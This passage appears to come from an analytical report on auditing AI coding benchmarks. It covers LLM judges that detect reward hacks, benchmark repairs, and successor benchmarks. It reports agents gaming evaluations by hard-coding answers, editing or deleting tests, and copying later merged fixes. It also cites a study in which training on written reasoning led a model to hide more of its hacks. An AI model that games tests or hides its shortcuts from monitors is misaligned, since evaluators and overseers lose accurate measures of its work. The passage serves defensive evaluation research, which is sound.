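These percentages are macro F1 scores, not the share of hacks caught, although the paper sometimes describes them that way. An F1 score combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of hacks it finds. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for clean traces. On a nearly even mix like this one, tossing a coin would score about 50%, and a judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught only about one hack in eight. On single traces, every flag Claude Opus 4.5 raised was correct, but it missed most of the hacks. It gained the most from comparison, improving by 34 points with groups of ten.

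Judges were much better at naming the type of hack when it left a mechanical sign, such as a changed test, than when they had to work out what the assistant was trying to do. They also did better when more of the traces in the group were clean, which is encouraging for benchmark audits, where most runs are usually clean. An evaluator who runs each task several times could show the judge all the attempts together.

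Many of the judge's misses came from taking the conversation at face value. The judge often accepted a bad solution if the user in the trace did, and it was lenient when the assistant admitted that its code was inefficient. A judge may therefore need an instruction to check what the agent did instead of relying on what anyone in the trace said about it.

Gabor and colleagues got much better results from judges on EvilGenie. They compared three ways of detecting hacks: held-out tests, an automatic check for edited test files, and a judge that read the problem and the final code but not the trace. They then reviewed the flagged cases by hand. On the clearly stated problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes as judges, and GPT-5 made one, flagging an honest solution as a hack.

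The other two methods, held-out tests and a check for edited files, were less reliable. Across all problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions that did not solve the problem in general, but the other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed every test. The check for edited files flagged Gemini 2.5 Pro for deleting the test script, but the model did so only after its correct solution had passed. Held-out tests are still a first filter that takes few resources to run, and unlike a judge's verdicts, their results are hard to manipulate with text written into the submission.

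The judges' good results are based on only about four hacks, the total that the two agents used for the comparison produced on the clearly stated problems. A judge that catches half of all hacks would catch all four about 6% of the time. Gabor and colleagues also did not read every unflagged submission, so they could have missed hacks that none of the methods detected.

The judges were less reliable on the problems with faulty tests, partly because the right label was debatable. In two of GPT-5's false alarms, the agent had calculated the correct answer and hard-coded only the number of decimal places needed to pass the tests. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem that had an incorrect test case. The judge had not seen the tests, so code written to match the wrong answer could look like an ordinary mistake.

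The two studies are compatible because they set very different tasks. In EvilGenie, a judge reads a short program in which hard-coded answers are easy to see. In TRACE, the judge has to find a deliberately subtle hack in a long conversation, and some types of hack, such as padding code with comments, are hard to tell from ordinary poor work. EvilGenie also puts many doubtful cases in a separate category for heuristic solutions. It notes that ImpossibleBench found judges substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on short LiveCodeBench problems, which supports this explanation.

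Answer retrieval falls between the two. EvilGenie's method of reading only the submission would miss it, since a copied fix is correct code. But the trace shows the command that opened a later commit, which is as explicit as a hard-coded answer. A judge told what to look for may detect it well, but neither study tested this, so an auditor has to measure the judge's error rates on the benchmark's own traces.

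### Why actions are stronger evidence than reasoning

A trace may include the reasoning the model wrote before each action. Kirgis and colleagues consider this reasoning especially useful because a model's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. But a model can take a shortcut without writing about it, and training can make this more common.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes how Google analysed an existing small run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words related to hacking, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

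An auditor who searched only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible, the amount of hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end of training. A written plan to copy a fix is therefore good evidence of a hack and helps auditors find runs worth reading, but a trace that mentions no hack is weak evidence of honesty. Outsiders can't tell how weak without knowing how the developer trained the model. Some models may also be better than others at controlling their written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has stronger control over its reasoning than any current one.

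Recorded actions can show what an agent did even if the model never mentions it. If an agent fetches the merged pull request and then submits the same change, the log includes the download. The log can still have gaps, for example if a search tool runs on the model provider's servers and the scaffold saves only its final answer. Recalling a memorised fix requires no command, so it leaves no recorded action. The model's reasoning may then contain the only direct sign of memorisation in the trace, and the absence of such a sign is only weak evidence that the fix wasn't memorised.

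### Cost, and who judges the judge

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that audits are too expensive. A leading model may have to read traces of a million tokens (word fragments) several times while the auditor refines the rubric, and the money might be better spent on more runs or tasks.

They reply that judging a run costs much less than producing it. An agent usually reprocesses the whole run so far at each step, whereas the judge needs to read the finished trace only a few times. If every step of a 100-step run adds the same amount of text, the agent processes about 50 times as much text as a judge that reads the trace once. The difference in price is smaller, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. More runs would also be no substitute for judging, because they narrow the margin of error around a score but don't remove any inflation.

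Auditors can save more by filtering the traces first. Dubois and colleagues suggest using a broad check to find candidates for a rare behaviour, such as flagging all internet use when looking for answers copied from the web. A simple program can run this check, so that the judge reads only the traces it selects. Human review may be the larger expense. In the invented example, reviewing the 185 flagged traces and 200 unflagged ones at ten minutes each would take 64 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 2,000.

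The other objection is that a judge is itself an AI system that needs evaluation, and so is anything used to evaluate the judge. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a finished trace is much easier than completing a task over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent judge. The TRACE results weaken this argument. Deshpande and colleagues were surprised that Claude Opus 4.5, which outperformed the other models on coding benchmarks, did worse than some of them at spotting hacks in single traces. Dubois and colleagues warn that judges can also favour output from models similar to themselves, which is a particular concern when a developer audits its scores with its own model.

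An audit can use an imperfect judge if people have measured the judge's error rates. Human labels are imperfect too. The engineers who reviewed TRACE had an agreement score of 0.78 on whether a trace contained a hack, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Checking can stop once the remaining uncertainty is too small to change the decision. If an audit puts the inflation between one and two points, more labelling will not affect a comparison between agents that are ten points apart, but if they are one point apart, the auditor needs to confirm more of the passing runs by hand.

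## Repairing, refreshing or retiring a benchmark

When scores bunch together, tasks turn out to be faulty or agents copy the fixes, a benchmark's maintainer has four main options:

| Choice | Threat it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the tasks and the grader | Task defects and, with sealed runs, answer retrieval | Contamination, and scores that may rise to the ceiling |
| Keep using the benchmark but measure more than the resolve rate | Saturation | Contamination, and defects nobody has noticed |
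| Refresh the tasks or keep them private | Contamination | Defects in the new tasks, and weaker comparisons over time or less outside checking |
| Replace the benchmark with a harder one | Saturation | Defects that only stronger agents will expose, and a break in the record |

Maintainers can combine these approaches. The revision of SWE-Bench Pro is mainly a repair, but its makers also argue for continuing to use the benchmark when scores are near its ceiling.

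### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They checked Pro's 731 public tasks against this standard in several rounds, first rebuilding 40 container images, some of which had leaked test files. An automated audit then flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised these until about 700 of the 731 passed the audit. The remaining 30 or so had faults that could not be fixed by editing the task.

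Two further audits looked for problems this had missed. In one, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and reference patch, without running any code, and flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and a judge model read the failed runs to decide whether the agent or the task was at fault. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new.

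Those 39 were hard to find by reading because the fault showed only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it. One task involves scanning the applications installed on a Mac and using the folder's name when an application's name is unreadable. Two of the four combinations did this and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test requires `Sample` because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending, a step the instruction did not mention.

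Twenty-three contracted engineers then checked all 200 flagged tasks, each in a programming language they use professionally. They spent 404 hours, about two hours per task. (OpenAI's agent-assisted review of Pro also ended with 200 tasks, but that was a separate count.) The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the audit had wrongly claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. After a final review, 68 tasks had been edited, 43 were unchanged and 89 had been removed from the benchmark.

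The engineers' rule when editing was that an instruction must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. They did not loosen a test to fit an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures. They also did not rewrite a correct instruction to fit a wrong test, and normally dropped the task instead. In one discarded task, the instruction defined a function that takes a single element of a web page, but the test passed it the whole document.

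A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone. The edit was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the competing repair, instead checked its 102 refined tasks by having models attempt them. A blind human attempt is better evidence that the instruction is complete, because a model may pass by using a memorized detail that the instruction omits.

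### What the defect counts show

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. They counted each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed:

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grader or environment fault | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Solution leakage | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
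| Low-coverage tests | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them had been giving wrong grades. In 223 of the repairs, the only task-specific change was to the grading files. Many of these changes made the grader run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite, which had sometimes run out of memory or time. That could make a correct patch fail, but not in every run.

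Excluding those 223 tasks lowers the count to 257, or 35% of the benchmark. Also excluding the 21 miscellaneous tasks, which had no confirmed defect, lowers the share to 32%. These figures are close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

The repairs raised scores in two ways. Some fixed the grading, so that a patch that had failed could pass without any changes. For example, the old grader could not add its hidden tests if the agent had edited a settings file that the tests also changed. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to this fault on the original benchmark and none after the repair. Other repairs changed what agents built. For example, all five systems in the comparison solved the Mac task once its instruction said to remove the ending.

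The process was better at making sure correct solutions pass than at making sure incorrect ones fail. The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with low-coverage tests and added a single check to the other. OpenAI's engineers had judged that about 69 of Pro's tasks had low-coverage tests. Either OpenAI's engineers were too strict or V2 still contains some weak tests. The blind solutions cannot show which, because they show only that correct work passes. V2's final check confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but an incomplete patch could still pass. Stronger tests, like those Yu and colleagues generated for SWE-bench, would give a better answer.

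Repair also does not remove contamination, because the fixes are still public. It raised the leading models' scores to 99% on V2. Older Pro scores are not comparable with V2 scores, and SWE-Bench Pro Verified adds a third scale. Dan and colleagues therefore advise maintainers to number each version and release all the grades.

A smaller repair is to change a leaderboard's rules. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* requires submitters to provide traces of every passing run on version 2.0. Runs that passed by reward hacking now score zero, and the maintainers remove submissions that cheated. These rules make false passes easier to find without changing the tasks. They help less with false failures, because submitters do not have to provide traces of failed runs.

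### Keeping a benchmark after its scores reach the ceiling

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers give up on benchmarks too early. Nadgir and colleagues call the usual practice "retire-and-replace" and instead kept working with an existing benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. Each of its 45 tasks gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper, and the agent has to get the code running and report a particular result.

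Once agents were scoring near the ceiling, the researchers used a judge model to search the traces for good work that the grader had failed, wrong methods that it had passed, and answers that an agent could read from a file without running the paper's code. People then read every failed run and every run the judge had flagged. They found shortcuts in 20 of the 45 tasks and errors in 15, including wrong answer keys and tasks that were impossible to solve. Some tasks may have had both problems, so between 20 and 35 were affected. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to encounter these problems.

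The corrected version, CORE-Bench v1.1, has 39 tasks, of which 10 are new. The best agent scored 100% and several others failed only one task, which shows that the best agents can do nearly all these tasks without the shortcuts. With only 39 tasks, however, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 91%. The small overall change in scores does not show that the shortcuts had little effect, because correcting errors tends to raise scores while closing shortcuts tends to lower them.

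Scores were also high on 19 tasks from other fields, including physics and engineering, where twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%. These scores are a little generous because Nadgir and colleagues, after seeing the results, looked for errors only in tasks the agents had failed. They removed five tasks and regraded another. They may have been right about each one, but they could not have found undeserved passes this way.

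The resolve rate no longer separated the best agents on v1.1, but it still showed large effects of the scaffold:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Effort settings differ between some of these runs, so the gaps are not due to the scaffold alone. Even so, CORE-Agent had the highest score with Opus 4.6 and by far the lowest with GPT-5.4, so no scaffold was best for every model. Combinations with equal scores could also have different abilities. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

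Some agents with the same score differed in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but the Codex model cost about 60% less. Agents also differed in reliability. In repeated runs of five agents, the most accurate was also the most consistent. The five reported an average confidence of 32% but were right 93% of the time. None could tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so a user could not rely on their stated confidence to decide which results to check.

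SWE-Bench Pro V2 can serve the same purpose. Kimi K3 solved 96.0% of the tasks with the Pi scaffold and 97.5% with mini-swe-agent, but Pi used half as many tokens per solved task. Dan and colleagues also suggest using V2 to check new versions of a coding product. If the new version fails a task that all recent systems solve, something has probably broken.

A maintainer could also measure cost and reliability on a harder benchmark, and Nadgir and colleagues say evaluators should not wait for saturation to do so. But costs are easier to compare on a benchmark near its ceiling, because the agents complete nearly the same work. On a harder benchmark, an agent's average cost depends heavily on what it does when it fails. In the V2 scaffold study, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median successful one.

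Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether agents help people do this kind of work. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. They worked without AI in 25 sessions and with GPT-5.4 in another 25, each capped at three hours. Sessions without the agent lasted an estimated 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five sessions without the agent reached the time limit and none with it did.

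The experiment measured speed, not correctness, because the researchers had no independently verified results to compare with. The participants were also authors of the study and knew when they had an agent's help. The experiment is still more direct evidence of usefulness than another point on the resolve rate.

### Collecting new tasks continuously

A model cannot have trained on tasks created after its training ended, so SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding recent issues from public projects. Repairing old public tasks does not give this protection, because models may already have trained on them. The protection is temporary, since today's new issues may be in the training data of next year's models. Readers therefore have to compare the date of each task with the model's training cutoff.

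The main drawback of refreshing a benchmark is that scores from different task sets are hard to compare. In the file-finding study by Prathifkumar and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found every correct file much more often on SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks than on its September ones. The model was the same, so the drop must come from the tasks or from chance. If a different model had been tested on each set, a reader could have mistaken the drop for a difference in skill. Maintainers can avoid this by running some older models on each new set, though they have to pay for those runs every time.

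Meta needs to refresh its benchmark because old tasks may soon stop working. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated process that turns the company's coding sessions into test tasks. Each task uses the exact request that a developer typed to an AI assistant, and the tests come from the company's codebase. Meta keeps this code in one huge repository whose search and build tools follow the latest version, and some of these tools expire after 30 days.

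The system builds each task by removing an accepted change from the current code and leaving everything else in place. As the surrounding code evolves, more of these changes become impossible to remove cleanly, so a fixed set of tasks would shrink. Checking every replacement by hand would take too long, so language models judge whether tests can grade a request and which tests are relevant to it. The system then runs each chosen test three times on the code without the change. It treats the first two runs as a warm-up, because they often fail for unrelated reasons, and keeps the test only if the third run fails.

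The model's judgements were about as reliable as those of people. In a sample of 100 requests, it judged whether tests could grade each request, and 87% of its judgements matched the researchers' final verdict. The two researchers had agreed with each other on 85% before discussing their differences. On whether a test was relevant, the model's judgements matched the final verdict in 86% of 50 cases, while the researchers agreed with each other in 70%. These samples are small, and an error rate of 14% would still let some irrelevant tests through.

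The process reduced tens of thousands of code changes to Harvest, a benchmark of 132 tasks. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about one percentage point of each other, and Jha and colleagues advise against choosing between them based on these scores.

Harvest's tasks are recent and private, but half of them have only one test that detects the requested change, so an incomplete solution may pass. Agents can also use Meta's internal search tools, because normal work depends on them. Jha and colleagues drop any request that names the accepted change, since an agent could look it up. An agent might still find the change by searching for its subject, so this protects less well than a sealed run.

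### Keeping the tasks private

Some companies write or collect tasks and do not publish them. Cursor builds CursorBench from private projects, and Meta cannot release Harvest because it contains the company's source code. A private benchmark can keep the same tasks for years, which makes scores easier to compare over time. However, testing a model through its developer's servers sends the tasks to that developer. Keeping test sets private has also not measurably protected benchmarks from saturation, though the evidence covers only four benchmarks.

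FrontierCode shows that a benchmark's tasks can be private even when some of the answers are public. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the benchmark from real open-source projects and does not plan to release the tasks. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the project's own change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. In the other 20%, the reference solution is the project's published change. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that this intermediate version scores runs zero if they are flagged for unfair internet use, such as consulting a source that contains the solution.

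The larger drawback of keeping tasks private is that outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI and other researchers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro because the tasks and tests were public. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

For a public leaderboard, refreshing the tasks is a better compromise than keeping them private, because outsiders can't inspect private tasks. Refreshing makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, but rerunning older models can restore comparability. A company that tests agents on its own code can inspect its private benchmark, so privacy becomes a problem only when it publishes the scores and asks others to rely on them.

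### Three successors

FrontierCode, ProgramBench and FrontierSWE make coding tasks harder in different ways.

FrontierCode has stricter standards for what counts as a solution. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers decided which requirements a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that misses any of these scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which weighted criteria it meets, including some for matters such as style.

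Several of the grading methods address faults in older benchmarks. If an agent names a function differently from the tests, a language model can adapt the tests to the agent's code. This would help with tasks like the pylint one in SWE-bench Verified. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. To check the grading, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference.

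Some of the criteria are matters of judgement. One task asks for a new function to print all warnings in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning but printed the other lines directly. The output was the same, but the patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably insist on using the function for every line. But the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so even a good human programmer might score well below 100% under such rules.

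Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere they use that figure only for false passes, and only in comparison with SWE-Bench Pro. Both claims date from June 2026, before the October revision of SWE-Bench Pro, and outsiders cannot check either one without the tasks.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2026, less than five months after the first release. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more requirements that a patch must meet. Cognition published scores for eight models on both versions:

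| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

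These models' scores span 28 points on the new version, up from 11 on the old one. Readers have to check the version number when comparing scores, because SWE-2's 50.0% on version 1.1 is higher than Opus 5.5's 45.5% on version 2.0, even though Opus 5.5 leads on both versions.

Cognition makes SWE-2, so the model's fall from third place to sixth is some evidence that the company did not design version 2.0 to favour it. The harder tasks are enough to explain the fall, because Kimi K3, the model that Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, fell by almost the same amount. The fall therefore need not mean that SWE-2 had become too closely adapted to version 1.1.

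ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a finished program to run and its documentation, but not its source code. The agent has six hours, without internet access, to write a new program that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes the 200 tasks, which range from small utilities to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. The tests check only behaviour, so the agent can organise its code however it likes, but it solves a task only if every test passes.

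Vetto, which builds tasks of this kind itself, audited the published benchmark and reports duplicated tests, opportunities for reward hacking, and problems with the environments and fairness. When a score gives partial credit, duplicated tests let an agent earn credit several times for the same behaviour. Vetto has released 50 tasks of its own with additional checks. Contamination is also possible because the original programs are open source. Vetto replies that a model that has seen a program's code cannot necessarily reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. That is plausible for FFmpeg as a whole, but less so for a small utility.

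FrontierSWE uses much longer tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* lists 34, including rewriting Git in another programming language and training a weather forecasting model. An agent attempts each task five times, with up to 20 hours per attempt, so testing one model can take 3,400 hours of agent time. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck, but 34 tasks are a small sample of such varied work. The BenchJack audit also found that agents in FrontierSWE shared an environment with the grader, so it is worth checking whether they still do in version 2.

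### Faults in newer performance benchmarks

Some newer benchmarks test whether an agent can make existing code run faster. Their graders measure running time, which varies between machines and from run to run. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three such benchmarks in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* All three had appeared at leading machine learning conferences in 2025 or 2026.

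The researchers ran the reference patches from all 740 tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each. They then applied each benchmark's original rule for deciding whether a patch was fast enough to include. GSO, for example, generally requires the patched code to run at least 1.2 times as fast as the original.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference patch faster than the original in all 12 runs | Reference patch met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
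|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Passing all 12 runs is a demanding standard. A patch with an independent 95% chance of passing each run would pass all 12 only 54% of the time (0.95^12). GSO's figure of 39 therefore looks worse than it is, since 91 of its reference patches were always faster than the original code. Patches that missed the standard were often faster, but not by enough in every run.

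A more basic problem with SWE-Perf is that its reference patches saved so little time that even small timing variations could hide the gain, though its timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains are small because SWE-Perf times a project's ordinary tests, which may barely use the code that the patch speeds up. If the reference patch isn't reliably faster than the original code, comparing an agent's patch with it is a poor measure of the agent's skill.

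The replay study also found that scoring rules affected the rankings. Eight agents appeared on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the two leaderboards ordered 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. Different tasks may explain some of this, but SWE-fficiency's scoring rule gives very large weight to an agent's slowest results. The worst ten of its 498 tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. Limiting this penalty changed the rank of six of the eight agents.

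These benchmarks may also have less room for improvement than their scores suggest. On 384 of 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches had held up in every run, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the reference patch. No single agent did so on that many tasks, but one that combined their strengths would be close to the ceiling.

### Writing new tasks or maintaining old ones

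When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. OpenAI argues that GitHub issues and pull requests make poor test questions because people wrote them for each other, often during long discussions. The tests that come with a pull request check one specific change, so they may reject other good solutions. An author who sets out to write a fair test can avoid this.

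Tasks written specifically for a benchmark can still have the same fault, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its model's failures on DeepSWE. Writing tasks also takes a lot of work. At 40 hours each, FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, while contracted engineers spent 404 hours repairing Pro. The repair figure leaves out the work of the people Scale had already paid to write the original instructions, but the difference is still large.

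Age also makes a benchmark's faults easier to find. If no agent can solve a new task, the task may be difficult or impossible, and the score does not show which. At least one system has solved each of the 642 tasks in Pro V2, so none is impossible. The best model on FrontierCode 2.0 scores 45.5%, and unfair criteria may account for some of the remaining 54.5 points. FrontierCode's makers look for such criteria before release, but no agent yet comes close enough to a perfect score to help them find any they missed.

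OpenAI observes that AI models can now find benchmark flaws that would once have taken too much work to look for. This weakens OpenAI's case for abandoning old benchmarks, because they are now easier to repair. Models can also help check new benchmarks. Cognition's automated checks on FrontierCode 2.0 found a security vulnerability in one project's published code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

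OpenAI's case is strongest on contamination, because repairing a task cannot undo the years its solution has been public. But purpose-written tasks are also exposed once they are published, so they need to be either replaced regularly or kept secret, and both options have drawbacks.

Someone comparing the strongest models needs harder tasks but should treat small score differences with caution until outsiders have audited the grading. A repaired older benchmark is often more useful for choosing among cheaper models or checking a new scaffold, because its faults are better known. Maintainers who introduce a successor can help both groups by running the same models on the old and new versions for a while, as Cognition did with eight models on FrontierCode.
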